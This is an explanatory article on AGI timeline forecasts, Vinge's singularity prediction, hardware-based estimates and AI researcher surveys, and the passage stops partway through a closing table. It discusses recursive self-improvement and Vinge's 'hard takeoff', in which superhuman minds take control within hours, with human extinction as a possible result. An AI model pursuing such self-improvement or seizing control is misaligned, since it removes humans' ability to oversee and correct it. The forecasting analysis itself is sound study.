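# AGI Forecasts for the 2040s to 2070s and the Singularity Prediction since Vernor Vinge

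## What a date for AGI means and how the singularity depends on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. For most of the 2010s and early 2020s, surveys and models estimated a 50% chance of AGI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2075. In 1993, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He expected it to end the human era, an event he called the singularity.

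These predictions are hard to compare because forecasters use "AGI" to mean quite different machines, and the year reported in headlines is a single point from a wide range of possible dates. Vinge's prediction also depends on a further development after AGI exists.

### What would count as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The field still has no agreed way to measure AGI.

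Many definitions of AGI are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work", but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Other definitions use human cognition as the standard. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and score systems in ten areas taken from human psychometrics; GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A much stricter definition by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Google DeepMind accommodates this range by defining levels of performance. As *Characterizing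 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes them, a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everybody.

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) chose a new term because "AGI" would have tied their questionnaire to a particular camp. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The research group AI Impacts uses the same term for a stricter standard. In its surveys, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply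 than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard between these two, which requires machines to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace this usage to Holden Karnofsky in 2016. The definition doesn't specify what abilities the AI would need. Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, which is far more than most definitions of AGI require.

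Suppose that in some future year an AI system can do all desk work, from contract law to programming to theoretical physics, better than nearly all professionals and for less money, but no robot can fix a leaking pipe. AGI would have arrived under the definition used by the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. It would not have arrived under the definition on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, because that definition includes robotics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

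| Definition | What it demands | Does the desk-work system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Yes |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive range of a well-educated adult | Very likely |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Depends on how one counts "most" |
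| HLMI, Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Only if physical tasks are under a tenth of the total |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | No |
| AGI on Metaculus, per 80,000 Hours | Includes robotics | No |
| Transformative AI | An effect like that of the industrial revolution | Depends on what people do with it |

Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. The "No" for Grace and colleagues may also not reflect how every respondent read the questions. Their survey lists wiring a new house among its tasks, but they suspect that some respondents thought of physical work when asked about whole occupations and forgot it when asked about tasks.

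FutureSearch, which charts how individual forecasters have changed their minds, uses a definition limited to "purely cognitive labor". Comparing one of its dates with an older survey's date for "every task" makes the recent shift towards earlier dates look bigger than it was. The lack of a shared definition also affects judgments about the present. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, covered in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said AGI already exists.

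Forecasts can also differ in which moment the date marks. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary use and when it visibly affects the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, but a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could still both be right.

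### How to read the date

A probabilistic AGI forecast is a curve showing, for each year, the probability that AGI will exist by then. The curve starts near zero and climbs, and it may level off below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks AGI might never be built. Forecasters usually report the years at which the curve passes 10, 50 and 90 percent. The 50 percent point is the median year.

Müller and Bostrom asked for these points in 2012 and 2013. The median answers from their 170 respondents were 2022 for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. The mean answer for the 50 percent point was much later, at 2081. Respondents could not name a year before the survey but could name any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise a mean a lot. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, their median is 2040 and their mean is 2133. Some respondents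 ticked "never" (4.1 percent of them for the 50 percent point, 16.5 percent for the 90 percent point), and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out. They could have included them in the median by counting "never" as later than any year, but not in the mean, which needs a number for every answer.

AI Impacts combines its answers differently. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI is feasible by year *t*, the curve for a group of *n* people is the plain average:

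*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The resulting date may not be anyone's opinion. If half the group is sure AGI will arrive in the 2030s and the other half is sure it will arrive in the 2090s, the averaged curve stays at about 50 percent for half a century, and a tiny change in the answers can move the median year by decades.

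In the 2022 round, the researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029, only seven years away, and a 50 percent chance by 2060. The other 50 percent covered every later year and "never". When a distribution has a long late tail, the most likely single year usually comes well before the median. HLMI arriving in 2035 would not have refuted the forecast, and neither would its absence in 2080. The forecast is often shortened to "AI researchers expect AGI in 2060", which leaves out this spread, the definition (machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and the instruction to assume that nothing badly disrupts science.

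Some dates are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' 25, 50 and 75 percent points are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Since 2050 is the median only under that condition, the year with even odds overall must be later. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, which a straight line between the published points reaches in about 2057. Ignoring the condition would therefore put the date about seven years too early, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.

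### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

None of these curves contains a singularity. The reasoning behind that idea is older than Vinge's essay and comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) fits in a few lines:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
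2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

It is hard to deny that designing machines takes intellect, but the step from one better machine to a whole series of them needs more support. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that a machine better than people at design can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, provided each machine does what it is capable of.

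The argument doesn't establish how large the gains in intelligence would be or how fast they would come. Suppose the first new generation gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. A 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, describes the opposite pattern. Computers double in speed after two years, and because the designers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Those intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. An intelligence explosion as Muehlhauser (2012) defines it requires much less, only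 that a program improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

Good's starting point is also well above AGI. A system that works as well as a typical professional does not "far surpass" the best chip designer alive, so a date for AGI is not a date for Good's machine. Chalmers covers this gap with separate premises. In his argument, AI will reach the level of an average human "before long" and surpass the most intelligent human "soon after". Soon after that, AI will be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he allows that war, deliberate prevention or lack of interest could stop the process.

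### Arrival and acceleration

Chalmers makes one claim about arrival, that AGI will come "before long", and another about acceleration, that more capable AI will follow "soon after". The word "singularity" covers both, and people who argue about it are often arguing about only one.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, in a line reproduced on organism.earth's page of Good quotations. He was wrong about the date, but that error is not evidence about what such a machine would do once built.

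AGI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. The desk-work system from the example might take over AI research in 2045, but a shortage of ideas might not be the main limit on progress. One other constraint, mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Faster progress in software might also be limited by the supply of chips, which depends on building factories. AI progress would then continue, perhaps quickly, but it would not be self-reinforcing.

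Acceleration could also come before AGI. AI research is one occupation among thousands, and a system could automate it without being able to teach a class or run a hospital. Rapid self-improvement could then begin before any system met any of the table's definitions of AGI. It would probably bring the AGI date forward, though, so someone who expects early acceleration has a reason to expect early AGI, even though the two claims are logically separate.

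Researchers answer the two questions differently. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists. Their median estimates were a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. AI Impacts asks how likely it is that an argument much like Good's is broadly correct, namely that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same years, the median date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047. An earlier AGI date is therefore not, by itself, evidence that researchers have become more convinced of an explosion.

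Interviews show the same split. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement, with AI systems designing better AI systems, is possible, but disagreed about when it would happen. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the companies.

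The dates between 2040 and 2075 come mainly from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting panels and websites, and calculations based on computing power. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2040, and the newest AI Impacts survey gave 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, and in 2020 Metaculus showed roughly 2070. The best-known calculation from computing power is Ajeya Cotra's, and Sarma and colleagues put its median at about 2050.

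## Vinge's prediction and other dates drawn from computer hardware

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out what technology will really do. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in which he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a kind of singularity, as impenetrable to us as the centre of a black hole. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the page and treats it as the first use of the term in its present technological sense.

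The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's prediction. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that John von Neumann had talked of technological change approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas his own idea of the singularity depended on superhuman minds.

### The 1993 essay

Ten years after *Omni*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways to get there:

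1. Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the first of these is AGI in the usual sense. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, and that the internet might reach superhuman intelligence first. His date is hard to compare with a survey's date for AGI because his prediction requires more intelligence than AGI does but allows it to come from sources other than AI.

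Vinge based his thirty-year estimate on hardware. The first three routes depend largely on better computers, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and he extended that trend without showing a calculation. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making this sort of claim for thirty years, and a prediction of "thirty years from now" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

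The two statements give different end dates. Thirty years from the symposium is March 2023, but the window ends more than seven years later. Vinge attached no probability to either statement.

Vinge's window may have come from an estimate mentioned in his essay. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's window. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His window closes two years before the last of Moravec's dates, which leaves little room for that delay unless one of the other routes comes first.

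Like Good, Vinge argued that each new generation of minds would arrive sooner than the last. He drew an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection tests a design by letting the animal live or die, while people can test many ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave us as far behind as we left the animals. He expected the change to be quicker than any earlier technical revolution and thought it might surprise the researchers who set it off. He considered human extinction a possible result. He spent much less effort on the step from human-level to superhuman machines. In a 1995 *Wired* quotation archived by Elon University, he called it a "small leap" to imagine superhuman machines following soon after human-level ones.

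He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If that was true, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound, Vinge expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex work of designing chips. There would be some very powerful computers and superb signal processing, but no machine would ever wake up. He thought this would probably look like a golden age, and also the end of progress.

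### His later remarks on the date

Vinge, who died in March 2024, kept the window for at least seventeen years. In comments added in 2003 and reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he called it still reasonable. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was, but Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. When friends asked whether things were on schedule, Vinge (2010) gave the same years.

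Vinge was confident about the dates but had considerable doubts about the mechanism. The economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of the essay on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998, and the posts he collected (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) include Vinge's own ranking of the scenarios. He put a very fast takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first. Second was no singularity, because people never get beyond conventional software engineering and fail to manage the complexity. Human enhancement tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into a sort of superorganism.

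In 2003 Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or even more than a century. A soft takeoff could begin inside the window and finish in the 2100s, so it is unclear which point in the process 2030 would mark, whereas a hard takeoff is short enough to avoid this ambiguity. Hanson had hoped the discussion would clarify Vinge's claims about timing and speed. He gave up, complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions on both but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

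### Reading a year off the price of computing

Moravec calculates his dates by estimating how many operations per second the brain performs, finding how many a given sum of money buys today, and extending the price curve until that sum buys as many as the brain performs. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his answers changed over thirty years.

Moravec's first estimate, in the early 1970s, compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and came to about a trillion (10¹²) operations per second. His colleagues found this horribly pessimistic, because AI researchers' computers had been stuck at a million for two decades. Later he based his estimate on the retina, which biologists understand unusually well. In the version in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points,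 ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Most of the risk of error comes from that last multiplication. It assumes that the parts of the brain that plan and reason do about as much computing per cubic centimetre as tissue that detects edges. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a figure ten times lower.

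| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | A $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

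These dates are not very sensitive to the brain estimate. Let *B* be the brain's operations per second, *C* the number that the budget buys in a starting year *t*₀, and *T* the number of years in which computing becomes ten times cheaper. The hardware arrives in year

*t* = *t*₀ + *T* × log₁₀(*B* / *C*)

In 1974 Moravec found that the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade, or tenfold every five years, so *T* is 5. If, to use a round number, $1,000 bought a billion operations per second in 2000, then matching a brain that performs 10¹⁴ for the same price would take a 100,000-fold improvement. That is five factors of ten, so the date is 2025. If the brain needs ten times more, the date moves to 2030, and even a thousandfold error would move it by only fifteen years.

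The rate at which computing gets cheaper matters more. If computing takes eight years to become ten times cheaper instead of five, the same brain estimate gives 2040. The budget matters too, because each tenfold cut in what someone will pay also adds five years. Budget cuts explain most of the change in Moravec's own dates. Between 1974 and the late 1990s, his brain estimate rose a hundredfold, which adds about ten years, and his assumed budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which adds about thirty-two. Adding both to 1984 gives 2026, close to his eventual forecast of "about 2030". He had stopped expecting anyone to fund an Apollo project for AI, so his forecast came to depend on when computers as powerful as the brain would be cheap.

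Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, applied the method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's, but he expected $1,000 to buy that much sooner, by about 2020, because he thought the rate of improvement was increasing. He then allowed most of another decade for the software, which he expected researchers to develop by reverse-engineering the brain. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell it from a person.

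Kurzweil puts the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045, basing the date on total computing power, because one machine as clever as a person adds almost nothing to a world of billions of people. He estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ operations per second (10¹⁰ people times 10¹⁶) and expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. At that price, worldwide spending of a trillion dollars a year would buy 10³⁵ operations per second, a billion times the capacity of humanity. Reviewing the book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarized Kurzweil's view that people would then transcend biology and upload their brains to computers.

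2045 is Kurzweil's date for the singularity, though people sometimes misquote it as his date for AGI. His singularity is also quite different from Vinge's. Vinge expected the world to become unrecognisable soon after the first superhuman mind, possibly within days, while Kurzweil's date depends only on computers continuing to get cheaper over a long period.

### Enough hardware and no software

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and the price curve does not show when anyone will write one. This is the main objection to every date in the table, and Vinge came to think it the strongest argument against his own prediction. In his 2003 comments he worried that programmers would attempt larger and larger projects and fail, and that nobody would learn to "teach" a machine or grow one the way an embryo grows. He offered a half-serious law in which the effectiveness of software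 rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under that law, the exponential hardware growth that all these dates rely on would produce only steady improvement. If hardware doubled in power every two years, software would become more effective by the same fixed amount every two years.

Moravec replied that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought that researchers could hardly find the right programs on machines too weak to run them, and progress in the 1990s gave his view some support. The computers available to robotics researchers went from one million to 100 million instructions per second in about five years, and robots began to do things like drive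 long distances. This is decent evidence that weak hardware had been limiting the programs, but it doesn't show that programs for general intelligence would be as easy to find as programs for following a road.

In a much bolder reply in the 1998 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had predicted human-equivalent computers around 2035, wrote that with as much computing power as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. With substantially less power, it would probably take ten. His evidence was his own judgement, and the claim went untested because he never received those resources.

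Others hoped to avoid writing the program by uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Nobody would need to understand intelligence to reproduce it this way. Vinge liked the idea because it gets around most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But an upload on a faster computer is only a faster person, and he doubted that speed was enough. He suggested in 1993 that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. Uploading also needs scanning technology, which develops on a separate timetable from computer hardware.

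If software turns out to be the slow part, AGI could arrive late but more abruptly. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that someone discovers the missing ingredient of AI when the computing power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful. The first successful AI could then quickly become millions of copies.

Even with the machines, the explosion might not follow. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested in the 1998 discussion that machines might eventually have millions or billions of times humanity's total computing power, and that the ability to solve problems could grow with it if the machines had methods as good as ours. That condition depends on software, but Hanson had doubts even if it were met. He replied that if total computing power drives progress, and keeps growing at its 1998 rate even once it dominates the economy, things would double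 about every two years. That would be extraordinary for an economy, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for what Vinge described.

### The prediction in late 2026

Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and that prediction had failed by the end of March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, scored far below a well-educated adult on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The essay's abstract refers only to the "technological means", so a defender could argue that the chips and training methods of 2023 were the means and that people hadn't finished using them. I think this defense is weak, because no observation in 2023 could have counted against it.

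The hardware forecasts were more accurate. Performance kept rising after the early 2000s, when Vinge had said it would level off in a world without a singularity. By 2010 he was reporting supercomputers that did a quadrillion operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found prices within about a factor of three of Moravec's 1997 extrapolation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in 2022 at $1,599, can perform about 83 trillion standard arithmetic operations per second, so personal computers roughly matched Moravec's figure several years before 2030. Kurzweil's figure, 10¹⁶, was still more than a hundred times what that card could do, though the gap would be smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI programs mostly use.

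Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure years before any program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. His method seems to have dated the hardware, a precondition for AGI, fairly well, but to have given little indication of how long the rest would take.

Vinge's greatest fear for his prediction, that people would never learn to "do the software", has nevertheless become much less likely to come true. In 2007 he said the signs of this failure would be spectacular project failures, then falling demand for advanced chips that nobody could exploit, then stagnation in hardware. Instead, researchers stopped trying to write intelligence by hand and trained neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, on huge numbers of processors working in parallel, and demand for advanced chips has soared. Vinge had named this kind of work in 2003 as one of the two trends most worth watching.

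The window for Vinge's prediction is still open and closes at the end of 2030. For the prediction to come true, someone must create or become a mind that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension, as Vinge put it in 2007 and 2010. High test scores would not be enough, since he thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Matching a professional at most desk work would not be enough either, although it would satisfy several definitions of AGI. As of October 2026, no AI system, network or enhanced human has met his standard.

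If greater-than-human intelligence arrives by 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date but only partly right about the reason. Falling hardware prices were necessary, but so was increased spending. AI companies now spend far more on computing than the few billion dollars Moravec wanted in 1974, and by Moravec's arithmetic, every tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by five years.

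## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

Hardware trends give little indication of how long the software for AGI will take, so forecasters have also asked AI researchers, using some version of the question since 1972. In surveys since 2012, the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of AGI have fallen between 2040 and 2068. Until 2022, the date seems to have depended more on who answered and what they were asked to predict than on the year of the survey.

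### The first polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reproduce five points from his graph: nobody chose 5 years, 1 percent chose 10, 17 percent chose 20, 19 percent chose 50 and 25 percent chose more than 50. Those figures add up to only 62, so they may be head counts, which would cover nearly all 67 people. Either way, the median answer is 50 years, or 2022.

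A poll at AI@50 gave a much more pessimistic result. This conference took place at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the summer meeting there that launched the field. The audience included every living participant of the 1956 meeting, many other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 respondents, 50 answered "more than 50 years", 50 answered "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years.

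Within a few years, two smaller polls found much more optimism. Twenty-one people at a 2009 conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. Thirty-five people at a 2011 conference gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. This is weak evidence that AI researchers had changed their minds, because people who attend an AGI conference probably already think AGI is worth working on. The earlier survey's standard, "every aspect of human intelligence", was also unusually demanding, and some people who answered "never" might have given a date for something more practical.

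### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom knew that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever they are made. They wanted a broader sample than a single conference could provide, so between November 2012 and May 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford. The third consisted of members of a Greek professional association of published AI researchers, and the fourth of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

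Respondents first answered a question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly so that they would consider what it would take before naming a year. The questionnaire used the milder definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions at the level of a typical human, and respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
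|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

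All the figures in the table are medians; the mean for the 50 percent year was 2081.

The overall median is 2040 largely because 42 percent of the replies came from the AGI conferences. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, and Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as "around 2040-2050". About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended an event that one or both of them had organised or hosted. Anyone who belonged to two groups counted in both, so the 170 replies came from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

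2050 is a better single date to take from this survey than 2040 because it is the median estimate of the most-cited authors, whom Müller and Bostrom selected for their standing in the field rather than an interest in AGI. However, only 29 of them replied, and they were older than the average academic.

The groups disagreed even more about how soon machines would go on to surpass every human in most professions, a milder standard than superintelligence in virtually every domain. The AGI group gave a 90 percent chance of this within thirty years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50 percent. The most-cited authors gave only a 5 percent chance within two years, so they thought anything like Vinge's hard takeoff, which would take weeks, was very unlikely.

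Respondents agreed little on which research approaches would lead to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48 percent. Artificial neural networks got 40 percent, faster hardware 37 percent and large datasets 36 percent, although together these three produced most of the progress of the following decade. A third of respondents chose a method that nobody had yet thought of. Whole brain emulation, the technical name for uploading, got 46 percent in the AGI group and no votes from the most-cited authors. The approaches respondents chose did not predict the dates they gave for HLMI.

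### Surveys of conference authors

From 2016 onwards, the main surveys sampled researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a larger and better-defined population than before. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, started the longest series with colleagues in 2016. They contacted everyone who had published at the two biggest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the previous year, and 352 people, or 21 percent, replied. The aggregate forecast was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, 45 years after the survey.

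The 2016 AI Impacts date of 2061 is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but the surveys differ too much for the gap to show that researchers had become more pessimistic. AI Impacts defines HLMI much more strictly, requiring it to cover every task instead of most professions. Its 2016 respondents were also ordinary conference authors, without a large bloc of AGI enthusiasts. The AI Impacts definition is looser in one respect, because it asked respondents to consider only feasibility, so HLMI would count as having arrived even if no business used it.

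Two other teams ran similar surveys before AI Impacts repeated its own. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Their median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99 percent of them within 50 years (by 2068). Because going from 90 to 99 percent adds 25 years to the forecast, a small change in the definition of AGI can move the predicted date by decades.

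Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in late 2019 and got an even-odds date of 2060. They also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. That group's even-odds date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. There is no sign that three years of progress had made them more optimistic.

AI Impacts ran its second round in the summer of 2022. It invited about 4,270 authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a result of 2059, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the underlying figure as 36.6 years. When Grace and colleagues analysed the next round, they also reanalysed the 2022 answers with slightly changed code and better data cleaning, which moved the result to 2060. The 2060 figure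 is the one to use, particularly for comparisons with later rounds.

The third round, in October 2023, was much bigger. AI Impacts added four more publication venues and invited about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected more to the questions about extinction than to those about dates.

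To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave different questions to different people. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) received 1,714 usable answers, and the aggregate forecast was a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Respondents were also asked how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, and 44 percent said "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot".

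The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10 percent. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Their aggregate date for HLMI was 2042. Researchers asked when every occupation, rather than every task, would be automated gave 2098.

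| Answered | Who answered (response rate) | What machines must do | Even-odds year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 computer scientists | Match adult human intelligence | 2022 (middle answer) | 50 |
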